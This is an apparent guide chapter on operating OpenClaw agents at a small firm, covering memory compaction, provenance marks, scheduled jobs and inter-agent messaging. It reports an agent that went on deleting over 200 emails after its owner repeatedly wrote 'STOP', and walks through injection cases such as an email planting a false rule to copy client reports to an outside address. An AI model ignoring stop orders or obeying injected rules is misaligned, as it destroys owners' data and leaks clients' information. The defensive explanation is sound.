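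The agent began deleting emails anyway. Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts and describes her screenshot of the chat. One of the agent's commands was meant to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on its keep list. At 6:00 p.m., Yue asked what it was doing. At 6:01 she wrote, "Do not do that," at 6:02, "Stop don't do anything," and at 6:03, "STOP OPENCLAW." The agent kept running commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone and wrote that she "had to RUN to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb."

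TechBriefly's *openclaw ai agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for meta director* (2026) reports the loss of more than 200 emails. Yue said her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, during which the agent lost her original instruction. When another user suggested that the agent might have had instructions to be proactive, she replied that she had deleted all of those she could find. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she wrote that she might have missed something and hadn't worked that part out yet.

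The explanation rests on her own account, but later research makes it plausible. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examines 44 real coding sessions in which users had given 269 constraints before a compaction. The next summary kept about 81% of them. It dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do roughly six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An agent can often work out what it was building from the half-finished work, but a half-sorted inbox doesn't show that the agent was supposed to wait.

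Repeated compaction makes the loss worse. In a separate test with three rules, an average of 0.92 rules had been lost after the first compaction, 1.93 by the tenth and 2.65 by the thirtieth, even though the summarising prompt included an instruction to keep constraints. An always-on agent with one long session could reach 30 compactions without anyone noticing.

A summary of an agent's conversation is dangerous when it omits the agent's limits. In *The Missing Boundary* (2026), agents given such a summary overstepped their limits in 87% of cases, while agents given the full conversation or a summary that kept the limits never did. *Governance Decay* (2026) describes an attack that biases the summary against a legitimate rule, so an attacker may also be able to cause the omission.

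The original instruction can still be in the saved history when it is no longer in the model's input. *Compaction*, documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, explains that compaction in that software changes only the model's input and leaves the full message history intact. An operator who scrolls up and finds her instruction may therefore wrongly assume it still applies.

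OpenClaw tries to reduce such losses by prompting the agent, just before compaction, to save important information. This was on by default in the November copy, but it is a weak way to preserve a limit. The model has to identify the limit as important, and the text goes into the daily note, which isn't in the model's context on every turn. If the sandbox prevents the agent from writing to its workspace, OpenClaw skips the save and compacts the conversation anyway.

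Yue's case shows only that a limit kept solely in the conversation can disappear. If she had put it in the instruction file, compaction would not have removed it, though the model could still have disobeyed. Only a control outside the model, such as an account that can't delete or an enforced approval step, would have protected the emails wherever she had put the limit. The surveying firm's mail agent has no deleting tool, so it couldn't delete the firm's emails this way even if it lost an instruction. Yue's weeks of success with a test inbox were also weaker evidence than they seemed, because that inbox was probably too small to trigger compaction.

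### Memory controls and their costs

No single control deals with all three failures.

| Control | Wrong note | Hostile text | Lost instruction | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance marks | Show where to check it | Can keep it out of long-term memory | No help | Useful facts from outsiders stay out too |
| Read-only instruction file | No help | Protects the instructions, but not the notes | Keeps standing limits in the context | The office manager makes every change |
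| Expiry dates | Limit how long it lasts | Limit how long it lasts | No help | True notes expire as well |
| Version history | Allows an undo | Allows an undo | No help | Old copies retain private data |
| Separate memory for each agent | Slows its spread | Slows its spread | No help | Agents relearn the same facts |
| Review of changes | Works if the reader knows the facts | Works if the reader spots it | No help | Staff time every week |

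OpenClaw's provenance marks have four values: `owner` for what the owner typed, `agent` for what the agent derived from it, `untrusted` for outside material and `system` for runtime text such as heartbeat prompts. Program code assigns the mark and stores it outside the note, so nobody can change an email's mark by writing that it comes from the owner. In the October copy, the nightly pass never promotes untrusted or system passages, however often the agent looks them up. The agent can still find them by searching, but the results include a warning that the content is untrusted.

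When a tool declares that its result came from the network, OpenClaw treats everything the agent writes until the next user message as untrusted. A tool that doesn't declare this doesn't trigger the rule. The office manager should check whether her mail tool does, because if it doesn't, a note based on a stranger's email could get the `agent` mark and qualify for promotion.

Even when the marks are correct, relying on them can make a mail agent lose useful information, because nearly everything it learns comes from outside the firm. A client's preference for phone calls is marked untrusted, just like the false office rule. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) tested a milder approach, giving doubtful sources less weight, but it protected the memory no better than no defence. Plain false statements making up 1.2% of the stored text removed two thirds of the memory's value. Excluding doubtful sources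 completely seemed to work only when they contained nothing worth keeping. At the firm, a person can copy the few useful facts into long-term memory by hand.

Marks can also keep good notes out of the agent's automatic context. If OpenClaw classifies `MEMORY.md` as untrusted after a write, it excludes the whole file. The Gateway logs a warning, but staff may notice only that the agent seems to have forgotten everything. The command `openclaw doctor` lists the excluded files.

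OpenClaw's design reserves `AGENTS.md` for people, but a tool with write access to the folder may still change it. OpenClaw's *Memory provenance and deletion* (August 2026 copy) warns that its rules for keeping a session out of memory don't stop that session from editing files directly. The office manager should therefore use an account that the agents don't have to make the instruction file read-only in the operating system. She shouldn't make the whole workspace read-only, because the agents then couldn't save notes before compaction.

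An expiry date in an agent's memory has no effect unless somebody acts on it. OpenClaw's documentation advises recording when a sensitive note stops applying, but also states that memory "does not enforce policy." In September, entries in the preferences file were supposed to include dates and show whether they were still active. By November, the documentation said to leave these details out, so the file no longer shows how old a preference is. The firm might delete supplier prices after a week and ask clients once a year whether their preferences have changed.

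OpenClaw saves the earlier text whenever the nightly pass rewrites the long-term file, and records a summary in `DREAMS.md`. For edits the agents make themselves, the office manager needs a daily copy of the notes or a version-control program such as Git. In a case study in *Taming OpenClaw* (2026), restoring a saved checkpoint brought an agent back to normal after an attacker added a false rule to its memory. But restoring a copy also discards every good note written since the copy was made. *MemSecBench* (2026), which tests 24 combinations of memory software, agent and model, reports that the main difficulty in repairing poisoned memory is keeping the harmless memories.

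A small firm can review its agents' memory in little time. If the mail agent adds ten lines a day, the office manager has 50 to read on Friday, which might take her ten minutes. A wrong line looks much like a correct one, so she should compare a few with the original emails.

### One false entry from writing to removal

Suppose the mail agent's model treats the false office rule in the 7:50 email as real. At the 8:00 check, the agent can't send anything, but it writes in its daily note that the office copies all correspondence about reports to an outside address. The nightly pass shouldn't promote this line, because it comes from a heartbeat, but the agent can still find it by searching.

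At two in the afternoon, a client asks for another copy of his report. The agent searches its notes for how the firm handles such requests, finds the line and puts the outside address in the copy field of its draft reply. The surveyor who checks the draft doesn't recognise the address and asks the office manager about it. She then works through these steps:

1. She pauses the mail agent so that it can't write while she is cleaning up, and saves a copy of its notes and the draft as evidence.
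2. She searches the notes for the address and finds the line in that day's file.
3. She opens the transcript of the 8:00 run, which leads her to the email. She moves the email out of the inbox so that the next check doesn't save the rule again.
4. She deletes the line by hand and looks for paraphrases in the other memory files.
5. She runs `openclaw memory forget` on the 8:00 session with the `--dry-run` option, reads the preview, and then runs the command without that option.
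6. She searches the other two agents' notes, because the mail agent may have passed the rule on.
7. She checks the drafts and sent mail since 8:00 for the outside address.
8. She rebuilds the search index, starts a new session and asks the mail agent how to handle a request for a report.

The forget command alone might have left the false line in place. It relies on records that OpenClaw makes when it automatically extracts memories from a session, but the agent wrote this line directly into a file. The August documentation warns that an empty preview doesn't prove that nothing remains. The command is still useful because it keeps the 8:00 transcript out of later memory searches. But if that session also contained other work, the command would delete good memories drawn from it too, and would do so immediately unless run with `--dry-run`.

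The office manager also had to delete the line before starting a new session. In the November copy, the plain `/new` command loads the notes from that day and the day before, so the false rule would otherwise have gone straight back into the agent's context.

The surveyor caught the false entry six hours after the agent wrote it, because the entry changed a draft that he had to read anyway. If the agent had instead falsely recorded that a client no longer wanted phone calls, the drafts would have looked normal, and the firm would probably have found the mistake only in Friday's review or when the client complained.

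## Scheduling work that runs unattended

Deleting a false note from an agent's memory doesn't help if a scheduled job contains the same mistake, because the agent receives the job's instructions again on every run. Anthropic says its own scheduled agents, Claude Code routines, suit work that is "unattended, repeatable, and tied to a clear outcome." The 7:00 briefing fits that description. The office manager still has to decide what starts the job, what the agent knows at the start, where the result goes and when the job ends.

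### What starts a job

OpenClaw calls its scheduled jobs automations. The 23 October 2026 copy of OpenClaw's *Automation schedules* lists five kinds of schedule.

| Schedule | When the job runs | Possible use at the firm |
|---|---|---|
| `at` | Once, at a set time or after a delay | Remind a surveyor to ring a client |
| `every` | At a fixed interval | Check the inbox every 30 minutes |
| `cron` | At set times on set days | Post the briefing at 7:00 on weekdays |
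| `on-exit` | Once, when a watched program finishes | Report whether a backup worked |
| `stream` | When a long-running program prints new lines | Report errors from the file server |

The operator can have a short script check for something, such as new mail, before each run of a recurring job, so that the model runs only if the script finds it. This saves money, but if the check fails and the script reports nothing, the operator can't distinguish the failure from a check that found nothing. The script should therefore report errors too.

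New email can also start an agent directly. Since OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1*, a mailbox watcher can pass a message to a restricted agent that can't send or change mail. The watcher is off by default. It accepts mail only from listed senders, so the surveying firm still needs a timed check of its inbox to catch enquiries from new clients.

A scheduled job can run at times the user didn't intend. OpenClaw treats a one-off time without a time zone as UTC, but a `cron` schedule without one follows the Gateway computer's clock. If the office manager sets a `cron` job for the 15th and for Mondays, intending it to run only when the 15th is a Monday, it runs on every 15th and every Monday. She should check the next run time that OpenClaw reports before relying on a new schedule.

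### What survives a restart

The scheduler is part of the Gateway, so no job runs while the Gateway is off. It keeps the jobs and their history in a database, and a restart doesn't erase them, according to the 24 October copy of OpenClaw's *How automations work*. If a power cut stops the office computer at 6:50 and someone restarts it at 8:30, the briefing runs late. Running missed recurring jobs late was the default in the 24 October copy of *Manage automations*, but the operator can tell OpenClaw to skip them.

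Recovery is harder when the power fails in the middle of a run. OpenClaw records each attempt to deliver a message before making it. If it can't tell whether an interrupted one-off message went out, it leaves the job disabled and marks the delivery "Unknown". It doesn't protect every tool action this way, so an agent could place an order just before the crash and place it again afterwards. A second briefing would only annoy people, but any job that changes something outside the Gateway should first check whether the change has already happened.

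### The main conversation or a fresh session

A scheduled job can continue a conversation or start a new one. The 7 September copy of OpenClaw's *Automation payloads* describes four settings.

| Setting | What the agent reads | Mistake it invites |
|---|---|---|
| `main` | The agent's existing main conversation | An old remark changes the result, or compaction has removed a limit |
| `current` | A recent part of the conversation in which someone created the job | Unrelated chat gets in, and older instructions are missing |
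| A named session | The job's own earlier runs | An error in one run carries over to the next |
| `isolated` | The job's instructions and the agent's standard files | The instructions leave out something the agent needs |

If a surveyor tells the coordinator in chat to "check the usual suppliers every morning", the phrase makes sense in that conversation, but in an isolated session the agent may guess which suppliers he meant. A job created in a chat normally defaults to `current`, while one created from the command line defaults to `isolated`, so the same instruction can give different results.

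Hermes Agent always starts scheduled jobs in a fresh session with no memory of the current chat, so the instructions must contain everything the agent needs, according to the May 2026 copy of Nous Research's *Automate Anything with Cron*. For work that depends on the conversation, Hermes has a `/heartbeat` command. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* explains that it sends a prompt into the same conversation whenever that conversation is idle and the interval has passed. Each conversation can have one heartbeat.

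A fresh session is better for most unattended work because the operator can read the whole instruction in one place and test it. It's also cheaper, because providers charge by the token (the word fragments that models process). OpenClaw's *Generated Docs Artifacts* (2026) reproduces a March 2026 code change with an estimate of about 100,000 tokens for a heartbeat with full history and 2,000 to 5,000 for one with a fresh session. At those rates, the office's original 144 heartbeats a day would use 14.4 million tokens with full history and 288,000 to 720,000 with fresh sessions. The saving is smaller when conversations are short, and many providers charge less for text they have recently processed. A fresh session still loads the agent's standard files, so it doesn't protect a job from a false entry in long-term memory.

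### From heartbeats to ordinary jobs

The May 2026 copy of OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* describes the heartbeat as a turn in the main conversation, normally every 30 minutes, in which the agent could follow a checklist in a file called `HEARTBEAT.md`. Version 2026.8.1 put heartbeat schedules under the same scheduler as other jobs and stopped reading that file. Operators had to run `openclaw doctor --fix` to move their checklists over. Otherwise, the file could remain in the folder with no effect on the agent.

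OpenClaw's advice to operators has changed too. On 9 August, its *Automation* recommended a heartbeat for checking an inbox every half hour. By 22 November, the index page of its *Automations* described the heartbeat page as a guide to turning periodic monitoring into editable jobs. The project also removed an experiment that extracted follow-up tasks from conversations, so an operator who wants a reminder now has to create one.

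This is an improvement for unattended work because an ordinary job has its own instructions, tool limits and run history, whereas in August a heartbeat left no task record. The drawback is that separate jobs may need more runs, since a heartbeat can combine several checks in one turn. This matters little for the surveying firm because only the mail agent needs a half-hourly check, which leaves 48 half-hourly runs a day instead of 144.

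### Rules for a run with nobody there

OpenClaw tells the agent in an isolated job that nobody is present to answer questions or approve anything. According to the September documentation, the final reply must be the finished work, not a plan or a promise to start. If there is nothing to do, the agent returns the silence marker `NO_REPLY`. It must report any failure plainly and leave retries to the scheduler.

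These rules are instructions to the model, so it can break them. OpenClaw checks for one common lapse. If the model's first reply is only something like "on it", OpenClaw prompts it once more for the result.

Standing orders are lasting instructions that authorize an agent to do a particular kind of work. They usually belong in `AGENTS.md`, which OpenClaw loads into every session, so the office manager doesn't have to repeat them in every job. The coordinator's standing orders might permit it to suggest a new survey date but forbid it to promise one. But a job with the `--light-context` option skips the workspace files, so it probably runs without the standing orders. If she uses that option to save tokens, she should copy the necessary limits into the job.

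Tool limits are more dependable because the Gateway enforces them. The operator can give each job a list of permitted tools with the `--tools` option. If she leaves it out, OpenClaw stores a job policy that adds no restrictions of its own. The "Morning brief" command in OpenClaw's documentation, which schedules a job for 7:00, doesn't include the option, so anyone who copies it should add a list.

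A job that runs a fixed command executes directly on the Gateway computer, outside the agent's command permissions, so denying the agents a shell doesn't stop it. Only an operator with administrator rights can create such a job.

Jobs also have time limits. In the October documentation, the defaults were 60 minutes for an agent's isolated run, 10 minutes for a command and 5 minutes for a script. The September page lists no spending limit for a single job.

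### When a job needs an approval

Suppose the coordinator asks to run a command at 7:00 and the command needs approval. OpenClaw sends an approval card to the connected apps, and the run waits. If nobody answers from a phone, the 60-minute limit will probably end the run at 8:00, half an hour before anyone reaches the office. The surveyors then leave without a briefing because of one request that may have been unimportant.

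By contrast, a job that uses an app connected through OpenAI's Codex fails if the app needs someone present to approve an action, and the failure message explains how to recover. For a briefing, an early failure is better than a long wait because the office manager can find out while there is still time to act.

She can avoid both outcomes by ending the job before the step that needs a person. The coordinator can propose moving Thursday's survey and finish its run, and someone can change the calendar after 8:30. The approval card also has an "Always allow" button, which lets later runs of the job proceed without asking. An operator should not press it just to clear a card that has been waiting since seven.

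### Where results and failure notices go

OpenClaw can post a job's result in a chat, send it to a web address or deliver nothing. A job can do its work correctly and still fail to deliver the result. Alex Rezvov, a developer who documented 16 incidents in one day of running OpenClaw, describes such a case in *OpenClaw Troubleshooting*. The scheduled job ran, but the step that should have announced its result finished in about half a second with an empty reply.

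Since version 2026.8.1, the run history has had one status for whether the work ran and another for whether the whole request was completed, including delivery. A run can therefore be "ok" in the first and "failed" in the second, so the office manager needs to check both.

Even two good statuses don't prove that the agent did the job. If the agent replies that it couldn't open the calendar, OpenClaw counts the run as a success, because the scheduler doesn't check what the reply means. OpenClaw also sends no failure notice, according to the 26 October copy of its *Automation delivery*. A run can also finish "ok" after a command has failed, with only a warning in its history, as OpenClaw's *Automation troubleshooting* explains.

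When the scheduler does register a failure, these were the defaults in October:

- It sends a notice after two failures in a row, provided the job has somewhere to send it.
- It sends no further notice while the cause stays the same.
- It disables a recurring job after ten failures in a row.
- If somebody created the job in a chat, the agent in that chat first gets a request to repair it.

These defaults suit a job that runs every half hour. With a daily briefing, the office manager might get no notice of a fault in the job itself until the second morning, and the job might fail for two working weeks before the scheduler disabled it. She should ask for a notice after the first failure and have it sent through a different chat service from the briefing, because a fault that blocks the briefing could block the notice too.

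The Gateway cannot send an alert while it is off, however it is configured. The briefing should therefore appear every weekday, even if only to report that there are no surveys, so that staff know an empty chat at 7:20 means something has gone wrong.

### How scheduled jobs go wrong

| Failure | What the office manager might notice | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The job outlives its purpose | Nobody can say who uses the result | Disable it, and give its replacement an end date |
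| Runs overlap | Two notes about one email, or jobs that start late | Give each task to one job and move the start times apart |
| Costs grow | More tokens per run for the same work | Use a fresh session or a cheaper model |
| Output goes nowhere | "Ok" runs but an empty chat | Check the completion status and the destination |
| An agent creates its own jobs | An unfamiliar entry in `openclaw automations list --all` | Remove it and deny the agent the scheduling tool |
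| A bad instruction repeats | The same mistake in every result | Disable the job, correct the text and check earlier results |

Overlap between jobs can go unnoticed because each job looks sensible on its own. *Automation & Cron*, one OpenClaw user's notes, describes a job that checked GitHub every 30 minutes while a heartbeat checked it three times a day. The half-hourly job was also failing with timeouts. OpenClaw runs only one turn at a time in each session, but two sessions can still work on the same email. All jobs share one capacity limit, so a slow job can delay the briefing.

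When someone keeps asking for the same thing, OpenClaw's agent offers to schedule it. It asks for confirmation, creates the job and runs it once as a test. But the confirmation step depends on the model's prompt, so a hostile email might cause the agent to skip it. Even then, the new job can't have more tools than the agent had when it created the job. None of the firm's three agents needs the scheduling tool, so the office manager can deny it to all of them and create jobs herself.

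Jobs can also stop without any notice to the people who depend on them. A job linked to the chat where it was created pauses when that chat is gone, and only the agent that owns the job gets a notice. If a surveyor had set up the briefing in a chat and later archived that chat, the briefing would stop. A job created from the command line has no such link.

### The cost of finding out late

Failure notices don't help when a job runs successfully but produces wrong results, so someone has to review the results. Suppose a job runs every half hour and the office manager reviews it once a week. If a fault is equally likely to begin at any time between reviews, it will last three and a half days on average before she looks, or 168 runs.

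For any job, the average is the number of runs per day multiplied by the days between reviews, divided by two. A daily review would reduce the average here from 168 runs to 24.

Running the job less often saves tokens, but only earlier discovery of the fault reduces the number of mishandled emails. An hourly check would run 84 times instead of 168, but it would handle the same mail. The firm gets 200 emails in a working week. If the fault is equally likely to begin with any email, it affects about 100 of them at either frequency.

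The average is also based on her spotting the fault at the first review. If she has a 50% chance each time, the fault survives one extra week on average, and the total rises from 168 runs to 504. OpenClaw will have deleted some of the evidence by then. In October, it kept run history for seven days and the session entries of isolated runs for 24 hours, so she would need to lengthen the session setting to read Monday's run on Friday.

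Many faults begin with a change to the instructions, the model or the software, rather than at random. If she edits the job just after Friday's review and makes a mistake, the job can run 336 times before the next review. After each edit, she should start the job by hand, read the result and look again the next day. A run started by hand skips any condition script, so she has to wait for a scheduled check to test the script.

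### A specification for the 7:00 briefing

The office manager can put all of this on one page. The amounts and dates are examples.

| Item | Choice |
|---|---|
| Owner | Office manager; a senior surveyor when she is away |
| Purpose | Tell the surveyors before they leave where they are going and what has changed |
| Schedule | 7:00 on weekdays, office time zone, from 30 November 2026 |
| Session | Coordinator, `isolated`, created from the command line |
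| Tools | Read the calendar; message the mail and web-research agents |
| Approvals | None; the coordinator lists anything that needs a decision |
| Time limit | 15 minutes |
| Spending limit | $10 a month, including the other two agents' work for the briefing |
| Delivery | Office chat, every weekday, even when there is nothing to report |
| Failure notice | After one failure, to the office manager's phone through another chat service |
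| Review | Compare one briefing with the calendar each Friday; full review on 15 January 2027 |
| End date | 26 February 2027, unless the office manager renews it |

Because the session is fresh, the job's text has to be complete. It could read:

> Read today's surveys in the office calendar. Ask the mail agent for messages that affect them and have arrived since 7:00 on the previous working day. Ask the web-research agent for today's weather in each site's town and for slate prices from the suppliers on its list. Write at most 150 words. If an answer is missing by 7:10, name what is missing and do not guess. Write a briefing even if there are no surveys.

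The coordinator doesn't need its chat-posting tool for this job, because the Gateway delivers the final reply. Leaving the tool off the job's list prevents a manipulated run from using it to message someone else.

OpenClaw won't enforce the $10 monthly budget. Over 22 working days, that budget allows about 45 cents a briefing, which the office manager can compare with the token totals in the run history each Friday. If her model provider offers a spending cap, she should also set one for the whole account, since a runaway job could use up the month's budget before she checks.

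Ending a recurring job on a set date also takes extra steps in OpenClaw, whose October documentation lists no end-date setting. Hermes includes a repeat limit in a job's record, as the example in Nous Research's *Cron Internals* shows. In OpenClaw, the office manager can try the disable command on a test job, then schedule it to run once on 26 February to stop the briefing. She can also schedule a one-off reminder for 19 February. If she forgets to renew the briefing, the surveyors will notice on Monday morning that it is missing.

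## Controlling messages between agents

The coordinator has to question two other agents to write the 7:00 briefing. Their answers may contain text that a stranger wrote, and the coordinator passes them on to all five people in the firm. The office manager therefore has to decide which agents may write to each other, how much of each other's work they may read, and what an agent should do when another agent's message sounds like an order.

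### Three routes between agents

An agent can send a message to another session on the same Gateway, start a sub-agent, or contact an agent that someone else runs. These options differ mainly in whose permissions apply to the work.

| Route | Who does the work | Whose permissions apply | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message to another session | An agent with its own tools and history | The receiving agent's | The sender borrows powers it doesn't have |
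| Sub-agent | A new run started for one task | The starting agent's, often with further limits | One task grows into many runs |
| Message to an outside agent | An agent on somebody else's system | Those set by the other operator | Data leaves the firm, and a stranger's text comes back |

The coordinator can't open the mailbox, but the mail agent will read the inbox for it, and the briefing depends on this. An attacker who manipulates the coordinator may therefore be able to use the mail agent's powers. Security engineers call a program misused in this way a confused deputy.

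A sub-agent is safer in this respect because OpenClaw applies the parent's tool restrictions to it. For the same reason, the coordinator probably couldn't start a sub-agent that reads the mail, so the firm needs session messages for its briefing.

### OpenClaw's session tools

In September 2026, OpenClaw offered agents these main tools for working with other sessions:

| Tool | What the agent can do with it |
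|---|---|
| `sessions_list` | Find sessions and see their names, agents and status |
| `sessions_history` | Read a session's transcript |
| `sessions_search` | Search the text of transcripts |
| `sessions_send` | Send a message that another session acts on |
| `sessions_spawn` | Start a sub-agent |

A message sent with `sessions_send` starts a turn in the other session or joins one already in progress. The sender can wait for the answer or continue with its own work. The receipt confirms only that OpenClaw has accepted the message, not that the other agent has finished. If the run ends without visible text, the sender gets the status `no_reply`. The coordinator should report this as a missing answer, because a missing answer from the mail agent doesn't mean the inbox is empty.

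After the first answer, the Gateway can let the two agents keep replying to each other. According to *Session Tools*, a copy of OpenClaw's March documentation, they could take up to five further turns by default, and either could end the exchange early by replying `REPLY_SKIP`. The operator could lower the limit to zero. In May, OpenClaw (2026) raised the maximum setting to 20 and left the default at five. The September documentation mentions only a built-in limit, so an operator should check whether her version still accepts the setting. The briefing needs one question and one answer from each agent, so zero further turns would suit it.

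OpenClaw may also post the other agent's answer in a chat. The office manager should run the exchange once and check every connected chat to make sure the mail agent's summary hasn't appeared in the wrong one.

The reading tools are a bigger concern than the sending tool. `sessions_history` removes text that looks like a password or key and cuts long passages to 4,000 characters, but it doesn't remove client data. It leaves out tool results unless the calling agent asks for them. When the mail agent opens an email, the email becomes a tool result in its transcript. An agent that the office manager had denied every mail tool could therefore still read most emails through the mail agent's history.

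Taking away the reading tools doesn't fully solve this, because an agent that can message another session can ask what that session contains, and the agent there may answer. Limiting which agents can send messages is therefore as important as limiting which can read sessions.

Claude Code puts tighter limits on what a message can contain. Its sessions have been able to message each other since August, but they can send only text that the model writes for the other session, not files or conversation history, according to Anthropic's *Week 32 · August 3–7, 2026* (2026). The model can still copy a private detail into that text, but the receiving session can't use the message to see anything else.

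### When a colleague's message sounds like an order

Suppose the mail agent reads the 7:50 email and tells the coordinator, "Office rule: copies of client reports go to this address." The coordinator may assume the office manager made the rule, because the message came from an agent inside the firm. A stranger can thus make an instruction look like the owner's without breaking into anything.

OpenClaw once made this mistake especially easy. GitHub's *GHSA-W5C7-9QQW-6645* (2026) records that versions up to 2026.2.12 saved messages from other sessions as if the user had typed them. Neither the receiving agent nor a person reading the transcript could tell them apart. GitHub rated the fault high severity.

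Since version 2026.2.13, the Gateway has marked messages from other sessions as such, both in its own records and in a note placed before the text the model reads. These messages still have the role "user", which keeps them compatible with model providers.

The mark shows which route a message took, not who first wrote the words, so the mail agent's own summary and a paragraph it copied from a stranger get the same mark. The model can also ignore the mark, because it is only text in the context.

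The office manager can add a rule to the coordinator's standing instructions that other agents supply information and only she can change a rule, a permission or a recipient. She can also have the mail agent report a fixed list of items, such as the client's name, the survey, the requested change and the time of the email. A false office rule doesn't fit easily into that list, and the coordinator sees less of the stranger's wording. Both measures still depend on models following instructions, so the coordinator's tool limits have to hold even when the models don't follow them.

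### How the default changed in 2026

OpenClaw's default for what an agent can reach with the session tools narrowed in February and had become much wider by September.

| Version | Sessions an agent could reach by default |
|---|---|
| Up to 2026.2.14 | More than some operators intended |
| 2026.2.15 | `tree`: its current session and any it had started |
| Just before 2026.9.2 | `agent`: every session of the same agent |
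| 2026.9.2 | `all`: every agent's sessions on the Gateway |

The February change followed a security report. GitHub's *GHSA-6hf3-mhgc-cm65* (2026) explains that when several people shared an agent, the session tools could expose one person's transcripts to another. The risk was low for a single user or a group of people who trusted each other.

In September, OpenClaw version 2026.9.2 widened the default visibility from `agent` to `all` and turned on access between agents by default. OpenClaw's *Release notes* (2026) present this as a convenience, because agents can now cooperate without the operator first enabling two settings. The upgrade kept any restriction that an operator had set explicitly, but operators who had relied on the defaults got the wider access when they upgraded. The notes warned about this near the top.

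By default, sandboxed agents can reach only sessions they have started, even when the Gateway's setting is `all`. This restricts what a sandboxed agent can read, but doesn't hide its own transcripts from other agents. The firm's web-research agent runs in a sandbox, so it can't browse the mail agent's history, but an unsandboxed coordinator with the reading tools could browse both agents' histories.

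The wider default also weakens the separation between the chat sessions that the office manager gave the five staff, because having separate sessions doesn't restrict the session tools. The coordinator could look up what one surveyor said while answering another. Even the `agent` setting permits this, because both conversations belong to the same agent.

OpenClaw doesn't consider the default a vulnerability. It treats each Gateway as a single trust boundary, so an agent that reads another's transcript reveals nothing the Gateway's users weren't already entitled to see. OpenClaw's security audit lists the default as informational and warns only if it finds signs that the users or agents have different levels of trust.

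That reasoning covers the people but leaves out the text their agents read, as does the project's case for running commands without approval. A stranger who manipulates an agent by email can use it to search every conversation on the Gateway if the agent has the session tools and no sandbox. The February default would do more to limit the damage. The September default suits one person whose agents read only material she has chosen, but a firm with a public inbox should narrow it.

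*Agent-to-Agent Communications* describes one operator's setup, in which only the main agent can list sessions and read transcripts. The others can send messages to a few fixed targets, so if one of them is compromised, it can't look up the email agent's session or read its history. However, the fixed targets are written in the agents' files, which the model may not follow. In the September version, a sender can also address another agent by name, so hiding session keys gives little protection. Denying the sending tool to agents that don't need it is more reliable.

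### Limits on sub-agents

A sub-agent normally starts with a clean context. The parent can instead give it a copy of the current conversation, which leaves less to explain but also copies any hostile text in it. In July, OpenClaw didn't give sub-agents session or messaging tools by default. Without those tools, a sub-agent is a good way to handle a risky page or document in isolation.

In March, a sub-agent couldn't start another one, but OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* explains that it could by September. The time limit in this table comes from OpenClaw's *Configuration*, which describes the defaults since 2026.9.2.

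| Limit | Default |
|---|---|
| Levels of sub-agents | 5 |
| Active sub-agents for each session | 5 |
| Sub-agents running at once on the Gateway | 8 |
| Time limit for a run | None |

In theory, one agent could have 5 sub-agents, each of those could have 5 more, and so on for five levels, for a total of 3,905 (5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125). Only eight can run at once, but that cap slows spending without limiting the total spent. An agent can also replace each sub-agent that finishes. Anthropic says Claude Code runs up to 20 sub-agents at once by default. In August, the company removed a separate cap of 200 per session.

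Deep nesting also makes results less reliable. Each sub-agent reports only to its parent, which combines the results and reports upwards. If each parent has a 90% chance of keeping a warning such as "this price may be out of date", a warning from the fifth level has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of reaching the user.

Cancelling a parent also cancels every sub-agent below it. If a full reset of a conversation can't stop all the sub-agents, OpenClaw reports a failure and leaves the conversation in place. A running sub-agent keeps the tool rights of the person whose message started it, even if the operator later changes those rights. So when somebody leaves the firm, the office manager should stop that person's unfinished runs as well as removing the account.

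Version 2026.9.2 also turned on Swarm, an experimental feature that lets an agent divide a job among sub-agents and collect their answers. Swarm follows the agent's existing permissions. The surveying firm's jobs are too small to need sub-agents, so the office manager can turn Swarm off and deny `sessions_spawn` to all three agents. A firm that does need sub-agents could start with one level of them and a time limit of 15 minutes.

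### Agents that other people run

Agents on different systems need a common message format. Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol now under the Linux Foundation, provides one. freeCodeCamp explains that in A2A, an Agent Card describes an agent and what it can do, a task is one piece of requested work, an artifact is the result, and a context ID links several tasks into one conversation.

Suppose the roofing supplier sets up an OpenClaw agent that answers questions about prices. An exchange would go like this:

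1. The firm's agent reads the supplier's Agent Card, or the office manager enters the address herself.
2. It sends a task, such as a request for the price of slate, with a secret token that identifies the firm.
3. The supplier's Gateway checks the token and opens a session for this firm and this conversation.
4. The supplier's agent does the work and returns the price as an artifact.
5. If the work takes too long, the firm's agent gets the status "working" and asks again later.

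The two frameworks have different safeguards, according to OpenClaw's *A2A* (August 2026 copy) and Nous Research's *A2A (Agent-to-Agent)*.

| | OpenClaw | Hermes Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Callers without a token | Refused | Accepted only from the same machine |
| Where an outside task runs | A separate session for each caller and conversation | A live session with the agent's usual memory and tools |
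| Default request limit per caller | 30 a minute | 60 a minute |
| Limit on back-and-forth turns | None listed | 5 by default, 20 at most |
| Request to cancel a task | Refused | Supported |

OpenClaw rejects requests to cancel A2A tasks because its A2A plugin cannot stop a run that has started. Reporting a task as cancelled would mislead the caller while the agent was still using its tools. The operator therefore has to stop a runaway task from her own side. OpenClaw also keeps A2A tasks only in memory, so a restart erases them and their history.

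Hermes filters incoming text and labels it as untrusted before the model reads it. It also logs each exchange and removes text that looks like a password or key from replies. These precautions matter because an outside task has access to the agent's usual memory. When an older version forwarded callers' tasks to another agent on the same machine, it built session names from simplified context IDs, so two callers could share a transcript. The current version refuses to continue those old sessions because nobody can reliably tell whose they were.

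In OpenClaw, anyone who can reach the Gateway can read the Agent Card, which lists every agent by default. To hide some agents, an operator has to name the ones to show. Since 2026.9.2, OpenClaw has rejected outside tasks that begin with a slash, so a caller can't issue the chat commands meant for people.

A token proves which system sent a task, but it doesn't make the text trustworthy, because the supplier's agent may have read a hostile page. Before OpenClaw had its own A2A plugin, freeCodeCamp recommended starting with outgoing requests to a short list of agents. This is still good advice, because the firm then doesn't have to let outsiders reach its Gateway. But even an outgoing question can reveal a client's address, and the surveying firm can get slate prices from a web page, so the office manager should leave A2A off.

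### How loops form and errors spread

Two agents can keep replying to each other even when neither is malfunctioning. One thanks the other for an update, the other confirms, and each agent treats the other's reply as a message that needs an answer. Agents of Chaos reports one such exchange that lasted for days.

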